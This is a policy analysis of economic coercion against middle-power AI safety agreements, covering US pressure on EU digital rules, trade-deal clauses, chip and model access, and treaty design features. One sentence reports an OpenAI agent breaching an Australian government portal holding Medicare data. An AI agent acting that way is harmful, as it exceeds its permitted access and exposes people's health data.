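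Chip tracking is also sensitive because the United States restricts China's access to advanced processors. A register showing where every chip went could help Washington find those that reached China illegally. Beijing's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and Chinese officials could easily describe such a register that way. They would have less reason to object if members kept the data from American export-control officials, though Washington might then object.

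China would probably also resist rules that reach its companies abroad, as it did over the EU's charge on foreign airlines. If a member of an AI agreement closed a Chinese-owned data centre for refusing inspection, the dispute could closely resemble the one over Nexperia. An agreement that condemned China's use of AI for surveillance might provoke a reaction like the one Norway faced in 2010.

Most members could probably survive a Chinese ban on their wine or fish, particularly if other members bought some of the surplus. But Japan's chip-equipment makers would find it much harder to survive a long shortage of Chinese yttrium, and members without mines or refineries couldn't make up the shortfall.

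## Pressure already seen on AI rules, chips and models

The earlier cases concern ships, taxes, missiles and fish, and they carry over to AI only by analogy. Some direct evidence has appeared since early 2025. The US government has threatened other governments over their digital rules, put technology clauses into trade agreements and cut off foreigners' access to AI models. It would probably use the same tools against a demanding AI safety treaty, but no such treaty exists, so these actions had other aims.

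### Threats over European digital rules

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance complained that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. He said America "cannot and will not accept that". Ten days later President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened those companies.

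Most of the later threats concerned two EU laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act attracted less attention, but in April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the act's code of practice for general-purpose models, which experts were still drafting.

In August 2025, four days after the United States and the EU published a joint statement on trade, Trump threatened countries that kept digital taxes or platform rules with new tariffs and "Export restrictions on our Highly Protected Technology and Chips". He had now openly linked the supply of chips to other countries' technology laws.

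That December the US trade agency named European companies, including Mistral, SAP and Spotify, that might face fees or restrictions in retaliation. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. It also barred four Europeans who campaign against online hate and disinformation. Breton had also worked on the AI Act, but the stated reason for the bans was censorship of Americans.

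The EU kept both platform laws and continued to fine American companies. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion under its older competition rules, and in December it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The threats may have delayed the Google fine, since Reuters reported that the EU's trade commissioner had held it up for a few days while the EU and the US were negotiating over car tariffs.

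### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

The EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI systems is the closest thing so far to an AI commitment weakened under American pressure. Chatham House, a British think tank, attributes the EU's broader shift from safety towards competitiveness to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth, but doesn't rank these reasons.

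European businesses and governments had opposed parts of the Act long before Trump returned to office. France and Germany lobbied during the original negotiations to weaken its requirements for the models that underlie many AI products. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The technical standards were also late.

There is some evidence of American influence as well. The Financial Times reported in November 2025, shortly before the Commission proposed the delay, that EU officials had been discussing changes to the Act with the Trump administration. American companies are also among the biggest spenders on digital industry lobbying in Brussels, which Chatham House puts at $175 million in 2025, over 50 percent more than four years earlier.

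The EU's choice of what to delay is probably better evidence of its motives than anyone's stated reasons. European companies had asked for a pause in both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models, but the EU delayed only the high-risk rules. Those rules cover uses such as hiring software and medical devices, so they affect many European companies, while the duties on general-purpose models fall mostly on American developers. If the EU had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would more likely have delayed the duties on general-purpose models instead.

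American developers did benefit when the Commission gave up its power to extend a code of practice to companies that hadn't signed it. Meta had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. The EU could also still placate Washington by rarely using its enforcement powers, which date only from August 2026. But the delay would probably have happened without the American threats, although the threats may have made it easier to agree on.

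Britain's restraint is harder to explain. The government promised to regulate AI, but Chatham House finds that ministers have instead focused on attracting American investment and moving closer to American business rules. In December 2025 the United States paused a technology partnership with Britain because of disputes over issues such as Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Fear of losing such a partnership may keep a government from ever introducing an AI bill, in which case there would be no threat to record.

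Australia may be the next test. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a government portal holding data from Medicare, the public health insurance system, and the Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November that Australia was planning tougher AI rules in response. Australia would be easier to pressure than the EU because it bargains alone and is counting on the United States for nuclear-powered submarines. But the United States would find it harder to dismiss the rules as protectionism because an American company's system caused the breach.

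### What Malaysia promised

Trade agreements let a great power seek concessions before a dispute begins. On 26 October 2025 the two governments signed the *Malaysia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), which gave Malaysia a 19 percent American tariff on most goods. The main text never mentions AI, but several articles would matter to a Malaysian government that wanted to join an AI agreement:

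| Article | What Malaysia accepted | Possible effect on an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | No discrimination against American digital services | Washington might object to rules that in practice cover only American models |
| 3.3 | Consultation before a digital trade agreement that endangers "essential U.S. interests" | Washington could get early warning |
| 3.4 | No demand for source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business | Compulsory access to models becomes harder |
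| 5.2 | Alignment with all American export controls | Tracking smuggled chips becomes easier to justify |
| 5.3 | American right to end the deal over certain new trade agreements | Probably none for a pure safety treaty |

None of these articles forbids Malaysia from signing an AI agreement. Article 3.3 covers only digital trade agreements. Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said on the day of signing that it required "just consultation" (Malay Mail, 2025), and the text supports his reading. Article 5.3 covers only bilateral free trade agreements and preferential economic agreements with another country, so it would not apply to a treaty among ten governments on inspecting data centres unless that treaty also contained trade benefits.

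But the United States has other ways to punish Malaysia for joining. Either party can end the trade agreement for any reason with 180 days' notice, and another clause allows additional tariffs to protect economic or national security. The main effect of Article 5.3 is therefore to let Malaysia know in advance what sort of agreement the United States would object to.

Article 3.4 would be a more practical obstacle. A Malaysian law that required American developers to hand over a model before selling it would probably breach the ban. The article makes an exception for regulators who need source code for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", which seems to allow inspections of individual companies. But the ban covers any proprietary knowledge, while the exception covers only source code and the algorithms expressed in it. A model's weights,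 the billions of numbers learned in training, are arguably neither. A developer could therefore claim that Malaysia may examine its code but not the model itself.

A register of chips would be safer, because it needs only the number and location of processors. Malaysia, which has a fast-growing cluster of data centres, has required permits for exports of advanced American AI chips since July 2025. Washington wanted these controls in order to stop smuggling to China, so here American pressure already pushes towards compute monitoring.

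Under Article 5.1 of the agreement, if the United States restricts imports of a third country's goods or services for security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must also adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree on a timeline for one. MITI, the Malaysian trade ministry, says this doesn't oblige the country to follow American sanctions. The article refers to a "shared" concern, which gives Malaysia room to refuse. Still, an American restriction on Chinese AI services could pressure Malaysia to choose between the United States and China.

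Other countries have made similar promises. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) compares ten of these reciprocal trade agreements, including those with Indonesia, Argentina and Taiwan. All ten ban discrimination against American digital products or services and restrict demands for source code. Cambodia also promised not to introduce digital competition rules that unreasonably restrict American commerce. Bangladesh's agreement lets Washington restore its original tariff if consultations fail to settle a breach. According to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Indonesia signed agreement on reciprocal trade including digital trade*, Indonesia also accepted the duty to consult before signing digital trade agreements.

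Washington has so far obtained its firmest promises from countries with the fewest AI rules, while the middle powers with the strictest AI laws have promised less. South Korea agreed that American companies wouldn't face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" under its digital laws, but CCIA classes this as a political commitment rather than a binding one. The EU's text is only a framework for later negotiations.

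### After the Supreme Court's ruling

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind Trump's country-wide tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia hadn't ratified its trade agreement with the US, and in March its new trade minister, Johari Ghani, told reporters that the deal was "null and void" (Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026)). But neither government had given written notice of termination, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026), so Stock was premature in concluding, in *Malaysia and the United States*, that Malaysia was the first country in the region to walk away formally from such a deal.

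Malaysia seemed to lose little at first, as its trade with the United States grew 10.1 percent in the first four months of 2026 (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026). But the Trump administration was rebuilding its tariffs under other laws. It imposed a flat 10 percent tariff that could last only 150 days, and in March opened investigations under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against practices the United States considers unfair.

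When the temporary tariff expired in July, a 10 percent duty over forced labour replaced it. *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) reports that Malaysia's rate was lower than some of its neighbours' and depended on promised labour reforms. By then Johari was again discussing ratification, and he promised to consult members of parliament before the government decided (*MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, The Star, 2026).

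In November USTR (2026) found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdened American commerce, and proposed more tariffs. The 14 include Japan, South Korea and India, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026). Malaysia faces an extra tariff of 18 to 25 percent. Even the lowest proposed rate would bring its total to 28 percent, Johari told parliament in December (Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026)). Malaysia is negotiating to keep the total within the 19 percent set in its US trade agreement (Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026)).

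Johari is now relying on an agreement he had declared void. It may not help him much, because it explicitly doesn't prevent additional tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices. In the exit model, this is a high *q*, the chance that a government is punished even after it concedes. Other governments have less reason to give up an AI commitment for a tariff ceiling if the ceiling doesn't hold. The ruling protected Malaysia for only a few months, so middle powers can't count on American courts to end this kind of pressure.

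### How Washington brought in the Netherlands and Japan

The United States has also persuaded middle powers to adopt restrictions on AI hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed it to ship one to a Chinese customer. American officials looked for a legal way to stop the sale, but according to Reuters, the machine contained too few American parts for US export rules to apply.

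Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to block the sale, and American officials showed the Dutch delegation an intelligence report during a White House visit in July 2019. The Dutch government let the licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of many American tools for making advanced chips. American toolmakers then complained that Dutch and Japanese competitors could take their customers. After talks in Washington, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in January 2023 to add their own controls. Japan's took effect that July and covered 23 types of equipment, and the Dutch controls followed in September. Neither country's rules named China.

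American officials later threatened the Netherlands and Japan with the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that they had raised the rule with both governments because the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron were still supplying and servicing equipment in China. When Washington expanded the rule in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had comparable controls. A government could keep control over its own companies' licences only if Washington found its rules acceptable.

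This was only partly coercion. Both governments had their own worries about China's armed forces, and the intelligence may have persuaded them. The United States had also imposed costs on its own companies first. The Dutch trade minister said in late 2022 that her country would not simply copy the American measures, and the first Dutch rules were narrower, so ASML could keep selling many older machines. The case shows that pressure can be effective when a great power asks allies for something they already partly want. They would probably resist more if pressed to abandon a safety agreement they had chosen to sign.

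Joining the controls also exposed Japan to pressure from China. In 2024 Toyota privately warned Japanese officials that China might respond by cutting off critical minerals, according to Bloomberg. China later restricted rare earth exports, but in response to remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister.

The Netherlands and Japan also have considerable leverage. Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, and Japanese companies make most of those chemicals. Without Dutch and Japanese equipment, nobody could build new factories for the most advanced chips, including those Nvidia designs. Chatham House calls ASML a geopolitical "bargaining chip" for the Netherlands.

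Using that leverage would be difficult. A ban on new lithography machines would take years to reduce the supply of chips, because existing factories could keep running. Withholding spare parts and engineers would work faster, but it would also hurt Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers. ASML's light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could stop ASML's production. The leverage is better suited to deterring the United States from cutting off chips than to winning a dispute over car tariffs.

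### Access to chips

The United States had considered limiting chip exports even to friendly countries before Trump threatened to restrict them. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have let companies export advanced AI chips freely to 18 allies while capping sales to most other countries. The 18 included Germany, France and the Netherlands but not Poland, Austria or Portugal. The Trump administration cancelled the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

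The rule would have treated some members of the EU's single market differently from others. If Washington used such a list against an AI agreement, it could offer one member unlimited chips while capping another's supply, and the EU's shared trade policy would offer little protection. The EU could try to redistribute chips bought by the favoured members, but American licence conditions might forbid it.

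### Access to models

The United States showed in June 2026 that it can also cut off AI models. According to Lawfare (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models. But as Brookings explains, Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone.

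Foreign users therefore lost the two models for 19 days, as did Americans. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use only three days before the order, so few people could have depended on it. Foreign users could still use older Claude models and other companies' models. The immediate harm was small, and Washington wasn't demanding anything from another government, so this was not economic coercion.

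It set a precedent, though, and Washington could make the next order more precise. Anthropic couldn't tell whether a user in Chicago was a Canadian citizen, but AI companies already refuse service in certain countries. An order to block all customers in a named country would be much easier to carry out and would take nothing away from American users. A hospital or bank that had built its systems around the blocked model would suffer more than someone who had been trying it for three days.

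How much such a block hurts depends on what users can switch to. Brookings notes that Chinese developers offer models close to the frontier at very low cost, and that anyone can download the weights. Neither government can take back a copy that a hospital already runs on its own computers. For many everyday uses, losing an American model would therefore mean switching to one some months behind. The threat would also hurt the United States by pushing customers towards Chinese technology.

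A lag of some months matters more in cybersecurity, because an attacker with a stronger model may find flaws that the defender's model misses. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes who got access. The first recipients were 12 partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 unnamed organisations. Britain's AI Security Institute also received the model, and Anthropic offered it to the EU after talks. OpenAI gave the European Commission access to its own restricted cyber model. Most other governments did not get access to either model.

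In these cases the companies, not Washington, decided which foreign governments to help. But a company that must obey an export order could not keep its promise to a foreign government if Washington objected. Chatham House warns that even countries closely aligned with one great power may not get its best models in a crisis.

Withholding models would also damage a safety agreement directly, because institutes can't test models they can't access. Britain's institute relies on developers to grant access voluntarily. Without threatening tariffs, Washington could tell American companies to stop cooperating with foreign testers. The EU is in a better position because it has a legal right to demand access to models sold in its market, but a developer could respond by leaving that market.

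### The case against safety treaties

American officials have openly opposed global rules on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, the Associated Press reported. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, and many American allies voted in favour. The panel can't bind anyone, so these allies lost little by defying Washington.

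The draft State Department letter comes closer to a demand about membership of an AI agreement, because it warns governments against combining Pax Silica with conflicting initiatives. It is addressed to the 35 governments that signed an American statement on AI in June 2026, a larger group than Pax Silica's signatories. The EU joined Pax Silica in late June, after France dropped its opposition.

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind this opposition. McBride and Thierer argue that the United States leads in AI and that this lead is an important part of its national security, so a treaty that slowed AI development would hurt it more than any other country. In their view, governments that dislike US dominance are using safety talks to "hamstring" the country.

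McBride and Thierer also doubt that a treaty could work. People within one country already disagree about what a safe or "aligned" model is, and governments with different values would find it even harder to agree. Limits on what models can say or do might conflict with the free speech protections of the US Constitution. Inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons because the components are scarce and hard to move, but checking AI systems would require deep access to models, data and code, which companies and governments are unlikely to grant. States also cheat when their security is at stake, and if the United States kept its promises while China did not, China could catch up or pull ahead. McBride and Thierer support talks on safety but oppose binding limits.

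Their best argument is the danger of cheating, which applies to any treaty without reliable inspections. Their view of the risks now looks weaker. They wrote that AI was unlikely to create new biological, chemical or nuclear threats and was strengthening American cyber defences, but fifteen months later Anthropic considered a model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release.

They also expected that training the strongest models would soon stop requiring such vast resources, which would make monitoring harder. So far, the resources required have grown instead. Brookings cites expected spending of more than $700 billion by five American companies in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and data centres on that scale are hard to hide. But matching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites to control a fixed level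 of risk.

McBride and Thierer argue mainly against limits that the United States would place on itself. An agreement among middle powers wouldn't bind Washington, but their argument still gives Washington grounds to object if members restrict American companies or demand to see those companies' models. It gives Washington much weaker grounds to oppose shared research or a register that helps catch smuggled chips.

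### If Washington and Beijing agree

The fear that China would cheat matters less if both great powers accept the same limits and can check each other. In May 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to reopen talks between their governments on AI safety, which had been on hold since 2024. They discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. China said in its own account that AI should remain "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke's December 2026 column, "The AI arms race has a new front").

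Inspections would be difficult to agree on. Chatham House thinks that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through a treaty when it could regulate at home. The United States has moved some way towards testing with a June 2026 order that asks developers to let government agencies examine their models for 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary and the examiners are American.

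If the two governments agreed on joint guardrails, they might press other countries to join, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A middle-power agreement with similar rules would then face much less opposition. One with stricter rules could face opposition from both powers at once, as the EU's charge on foreign airlines did. They could call it a duplicate of their own deal, even if it were the only agreement that let inspectors into data centres.

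## Design features that help agreements survive retaliation

Members of an AI agreement can write it so that pressure from a great power achieves less or does more harm to the great power itself. In the exit model, a design feature can lower the chance of punishment (*p*) or the harm it does (*c*), or raise the losses from leaving (*v* or *s*). The evidence that such features work is uneven, and very little of it comes from treaties that a great power was trying to break up.

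| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Backing by an international organisation | Statistical tests, on a related question |
| Withdrawal clauses | Counts of treaty exits, but no test of the clauses |
| Entry-into-force thresholds | Several cases |
| Exemptions for the strongest objector | Several cases |
| Domestic law and courts | A few cases, mostly without foreign pressure |
| Trade limits on non-members | One clear success |
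| Joint counter-threats | One ambiguous case |
| Pooling of losses | Reasoning |
| Independent monitoring | Reasoning and one partial case |

### Entry-into-force thresholds

A country that joins a demanding agreement alone takes all of the punishment and gets little safety in return. A membership threshold avoids this by binding nobody until enough governments have joined. The drawback is that opponents can pressure supportive governments before the agreement binds them, as they did with the proposed carbon price on shipping. How long they have to do this depends a good deal on who has to join.

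| Agreement | Needed to take effect | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 11 members with two thirds of world consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | 50 members | July 2017 | January 2021 |
| Rome Statute (ICC) | 60 members | July 1998 | July 2002 |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 55 members, with 55% of developed countries' emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 |
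| Nuclear test ban | 44 named countries | September 1996 | Not in force |

The Kyoto threshold gave large emitters a near-veto. When the United States, with 36 percent of the relevant emissions, refused to ratify in 2001, the treaty could no longer take effect without Russia, which had 17 percent. Russia used its position to get bigger credits for its forests and European support for joining the WTO. The nuclear test ban treaty is worse off, because it can't take effect until every country on a fixed list ratifies it, and the United States and China are both on the list and haven't ratified.

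The Montreal Protocol had a similar weakness but was lucky that the US government wanted it. The United States was the largest consumer of CFCs, the main chemicals the protocol controls, and its industries used about a third of the world's supply, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). If Washington had refused to join, almost every other consumer would have had to ratify for the protocol to take effect.

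If the agreement's entry into force depended on members' share of the world's AI computing power, the United States would have a veto. Requiring a certain number of members instead would avoid this, but countries with hardly any data centres could then bring the agreement into force. A better rule might require a certain number of members from a list of middle powers that have many AI chips or make the equipment for producing them.

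Governments can also shorten the wait by depositing their ratifications on the same day, or by applying a treaty provisionally before it takes effect. GATT, the main world trade agreement, operated provisionally from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995. But provisional members could leave on 60 days' notice, so this method is faster but makes exit easier.

### Trade limits on non-members

Many environmental treaties have rules for how members deal with non-members. Some only call for members to encourage other countries to join, while others restrict trade with non-members that don't meet the treaty's standards (*Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions*, 2023). The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example of a treaty with such trade restrictions.

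The protocol originally required developed members to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998. On its own, this rule would have rewarded countries for staying out. A non-member could have kept making cheap CFCs for export, or attracted manufacturers that wanted to use them.

The original trade rules in UNEP's *Article 4* took away those gains in stages. Members had to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. They then had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those too. From 1993, developing members could no longer export the chemicals to non-members.

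Developed members could still export them, but from 1993 exports to non-members counted against the exporter's own shrinking consumption allowance. The protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes and exported 30 would normally count as consuming 70. Under the new rule, if those 30 tonnes went to a non-member, the country counted as consuming all 100. This gave exporters a reason to persuade their customers to join.

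Members also considered banning goods made *with* CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. They decided this wasn't feasible. An AI agreement would have the same trouble with software written by a model that broke the agreement's rules, because the finished program may carry no trace of the model.

The protocol let members treat a non-member as a member if it met the limits and reported its data. The penalty was therefore aimed at countries that undermined the limits rather than at every country that refused to sign.

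Trade limits raise the penalty *s*, and raise it more as membership grows. Suppose each member that restricts trade with an outside country adds 0.5 to that country's *s*. A member with a *v* of 2 that faces an expected punishment of 5 needs an *s* above 3 to stay, so it stays only if at least seven others do. Such members would stay in a group of ten but leave a group of five. An entry-into-force threshold of eight would keep the agreement from starting too small, but if it started with exactly eight members, one exit could lead the rest to leave.

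The Montreal Protocol had 163 members by 1997 and included every country by 2009, according to the WTO. It is hard to say how much the trade limits contributed. Accounts of the protocol often name South Korea as a country that joined because of them. But the protocol also gave poorer countries money and extra time, and according to the OECD report, DuPont, the leading American producer, had announced in 1986 that substitutes could be ready within five years. Since nearly everyone joined, members seldom had to apply the limits, so there are few cases to study.

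The largest economies also backed the protocol's trade limits. The United States and China would be outside an AI agreement among middle powers and would supply most of the restricted product, so refusing American chips and models would hurt the members first. Shepherd (2014), in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, argued that similar provisions could widen American participation in the climate agreement due in 2015, but the Paris Agreement included none, so nobody has tested the idea on a great power. Trade limits look more useful for the smaller task of stopping companies from moving data centres to a country that stays out in order to attract them.

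### Withdrawal clauses

Governments seldom leave treaties. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, equal to 3–4 percent of ratifications. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 withdrawals from nearly 500 international organisations since 1945. They found that states were more likely to leave when their foreign policy diverged from that of other members and when others had already left, and that rising nationalism was not the main driver.

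The second result matters more for an AI agreement because it suggests that the priority is to prevent the first exit. States that leave one after another may share the same grievance, so the pattern doesn't prove that one exit causes the next. The counts also include only open withdrawals, but a government under pressure can usually do something less conspicuous.

A notice period can give voters time to reverse an exit, as in Hungary. The Gambia cancelled its withdrawal from the ICC in 2017 after the president who had given notice lost an election. If a member has to keep admitting inspectors for a year after giving notice, the coercer also has to wait a year for inspections to end. But a notice period keeps a country in an agreement only if its domestic politics change in time. Burundi and the Philippines let their notice run out and left the court.

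Some treaties also forbid withdrawal in their first years. A party to the Paris Agreement could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to wait another year to leave. President Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, and his successor rejoined within months. When Trump withdrew again in 2025, the three-year restriction had expired, so the exit took one year.

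A three-year ban on withdrawal would cover the period when trade pressure should do the most damage, if Morgan and Kobayashi are right that most of the harm comes from adjustment. However, a government may refuse to join an agreement it can't leave, especially when nobody knows what AI will look like in three years. A government that joins and later wants to leave can stop enforcing the rules. The Council of Europe's AI convention, by contrast, has no minimum membership period.

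### Domestic law and courts

A minister who can't legally grant a concession is harder to coerce. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain strength by giving up the freedom to concede. This works only if the coercer knows about the constraint before making the threat and believes it is binding.

The Nexperia dispute offers some support for having courts enforce commitments, because the Dutch government suspended its own order while the Amsterdam court's measures stayed in force. China could put pressure on the economy minister by disrupting car production, but the judges were responsible only for deciding the case.

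A South African court stopped the country from leaving the ICC. The government gave notice in 2016, after criticism for failing to arrest Sudan's president during a visit. In February 2017 the High Court in Pretoria ruled the notice unconstitutional because parliament hadn't approved it, and the government withdrew it. Nobody had threatened South Africa to make it leave, so the case shows only that a court can undo a minister's decision.

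Courts can also review side deals. Ghana took in two former Guantánamo detainees in 2016 under an agreement with the United States. The next year, its Supreme Court ruled that the government should have asked parliament first. Parliament then approved the agreement, and the two men stayed. A vote doesn't prevent a concession the ruling party wants, but it makes the concession public. Publicity would be useful against a promise never to inspect American companies, which is valuable to a government mainly because voters don't hear of it.

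Putting a commitment into law doesn't protect it if the executive can stop applying the law before the legislature repeals it. Canada's government stopped collecting its digital services tax months before parliament repealed the tax. An AI law would be harder to suspend in this way if an independent regulator had a duty to inspect, and if companies or campaign groups could sue the regulator for failing to do so.

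A coercer may also punish a government for something the government can't control, as China punished Norway over the Nobel Prize. The Norwegian government eventually gave China a promise about its own future conduct, which it could control.

### Pooling losses and threatening back

The earlier arithmetic suggests that members could pool losses to keep a threatened member in the agreement at little cost to each of the others, but nobody has tried this on a significant scale. When China blocked Lithuanian exports, Taiwan promised Lithuania a $200 million investment fund and $1 billion in credit. The EU's main financial contribution was to let Lithuania spend €130 million of its own money on subsidies for the affected companies.

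According to GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, the European Commission has announced a solidarity mechanism, due in December 2026, for member states that face coercion. A solidarity fund would be more convincing if members paid in beforehand, because each would be tempted to hold back once another had become the target. It would also need a rule for telling coercion from an ordinary trade dispute, which is difficult when the punishment takes a form such as slow salmon inspections.

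In *Collective Resilience*, the political scientist Victor Cha (2023) proposes that countries facing Chinese coercion threaten to retaliate together. China depends on these countries for some goods, and they could jointly promise to cut off those goods if Beijing punished any one of them. A single country would be afraid to make this threat, but China might not want to lose several important suppliers at once. According to Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade*, Cha's 2026 book on the subject draws on more than 600 cases of Chinese pressure on states, companies and individuals.

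Those cases are evidence of how often China applies pressure, but not that a joint threat would stop it, since no group of countries has made one in this form. Drezner points out that most of China's targets have made no major change in alignment and have offered symbolic commitments at most. If so, deterring China may bring less benefit than it seems to, though symbolic commitments could still harm an AI agreement. Drezner also describes Cha's plan as led by the United States. It would not help middle powers resist Washington unless they drew up a list of goods that American companies need.

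Katada (2026) opposes all collective retaliation, arguing that the problem is lopsided dependence and that countries should widen their trade networks instead of making more threats. Diversification carries less risk of escalation, but it takes years.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has gone further than anyone else in writing a joint counter-threat into law. According to GMF's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*, discussion of the law began after the first Trump administration put tariffs on European steel and threatened companies building a Russian gas pipeline, and China's pressure on Lithuania in 2021 was the immediate trigger.

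European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023) defines economic coercion as applying or threatening a measure that affects trade or investment in order to change a particular act of the EU or a member state. Tariffs over the AI Act would qualify, and so would cutting off chips because a member had joined a monitoring treaty. A visa ban on officials or a hint about NATO probably wouldn't, because neither is a trade or investment measure. The procedure has four steps:

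1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, normally for no more than four months.
2. The Council, in which the national governments sit, decides whether it is coercion, normally within ten weeks. This takes a qualified majority, which Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2026) spells out as at least 15 states with 65 percent of the EU's population.
3. The Commission asks the foreign government to stop and offers talks. It normally has up to six months to judge whether they have failed.
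4. The Commission proposes countermeasures and a committee of national representatives votes on them. If there is no qualified majority for or against, the Commission can't adopt the draft, though it may amend it or appeal to a higher committee.

The countermeasures can include tariffs, export bans, exclusion from public contracts, limits on services and banking, and the suspension of patents or copyright. They can't exceed the injury to the EU. The process lasts about a year if every step takes its normal maximum, and at least six months according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. By comparison, Total announced after eight days that it would leave Iran, and Canada gave up its tax after two.

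The vote on whether coercion has happened is probably a bigger obstacle than the timetable. GTPO, a European trade policy research group, compiled 27 public episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. No episode directly targeted or especially exposed more than seven states, while the Council needs 15 votes, and 12 of the 27 members don't appear in the data. A country under pressure therefore has to persuade other members to risk retaliation on its behalf.

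GTPO proposes that the Commission decide whether a measure is coercion, partly on the basis of published indicators, while member states control the response. Since a finding alone does not penalize the coercer, it shouldn't have to wait for governments that are nervous about what comes later. This would be faster, but if the Commission declared that a country was being coerced and the member states then refused to act, the next threat from Brussels would be less credible than if the Commission had said nothing.

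France and Germany have asked for a new rapid-response measure, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, reply that the EU already has the tool it needs against coercion but lacks the political will to use it. New tools can attract threats even before they are adopted. In November 2026, China threatened to retaliate over a trade "kill-switch" that the EU was considering, according to Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade "kill-switch"* (2026).

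### What happened over Greenland

The instrument came closest to being tested in January 2026. While the United States was pressing to acquire Greenland, eight European countries, six of them in the EU, announced that they would station troops there. On 17 January President Trump threatened all eight with tariffs of 10 percent from 1 February, rising to 25 percent by June, unless they supported an American purchase. He dropped the threat on 21 January.

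The EU had two ways to retaliate. One was the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but Associated Press (2026) reported that most of the 27 members were sceptical about using it. Parrock's *EU to stay 'cordial' with US after Trump's Greenland threats* (2026) reported that France was in favour and Germany hesitated. The other was a package of tariffs on about €93 billion of American goods, which the EU had adopted in 2025 and then suspended. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) points out that the suspension would expire on 7 February unless the Commission proposed to extend it.

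The second threat was probably more credible, because it would take effect if the EU did nothing, and divided governments find it easier to do nothing than to act. Triggering the Anti-Coercion Instrument would have required at least 15 governments to agree within days to confront the United States. The European Parliament had also stalled a law removing tariffs on American industrial goods, which gave the United States something else to lose.

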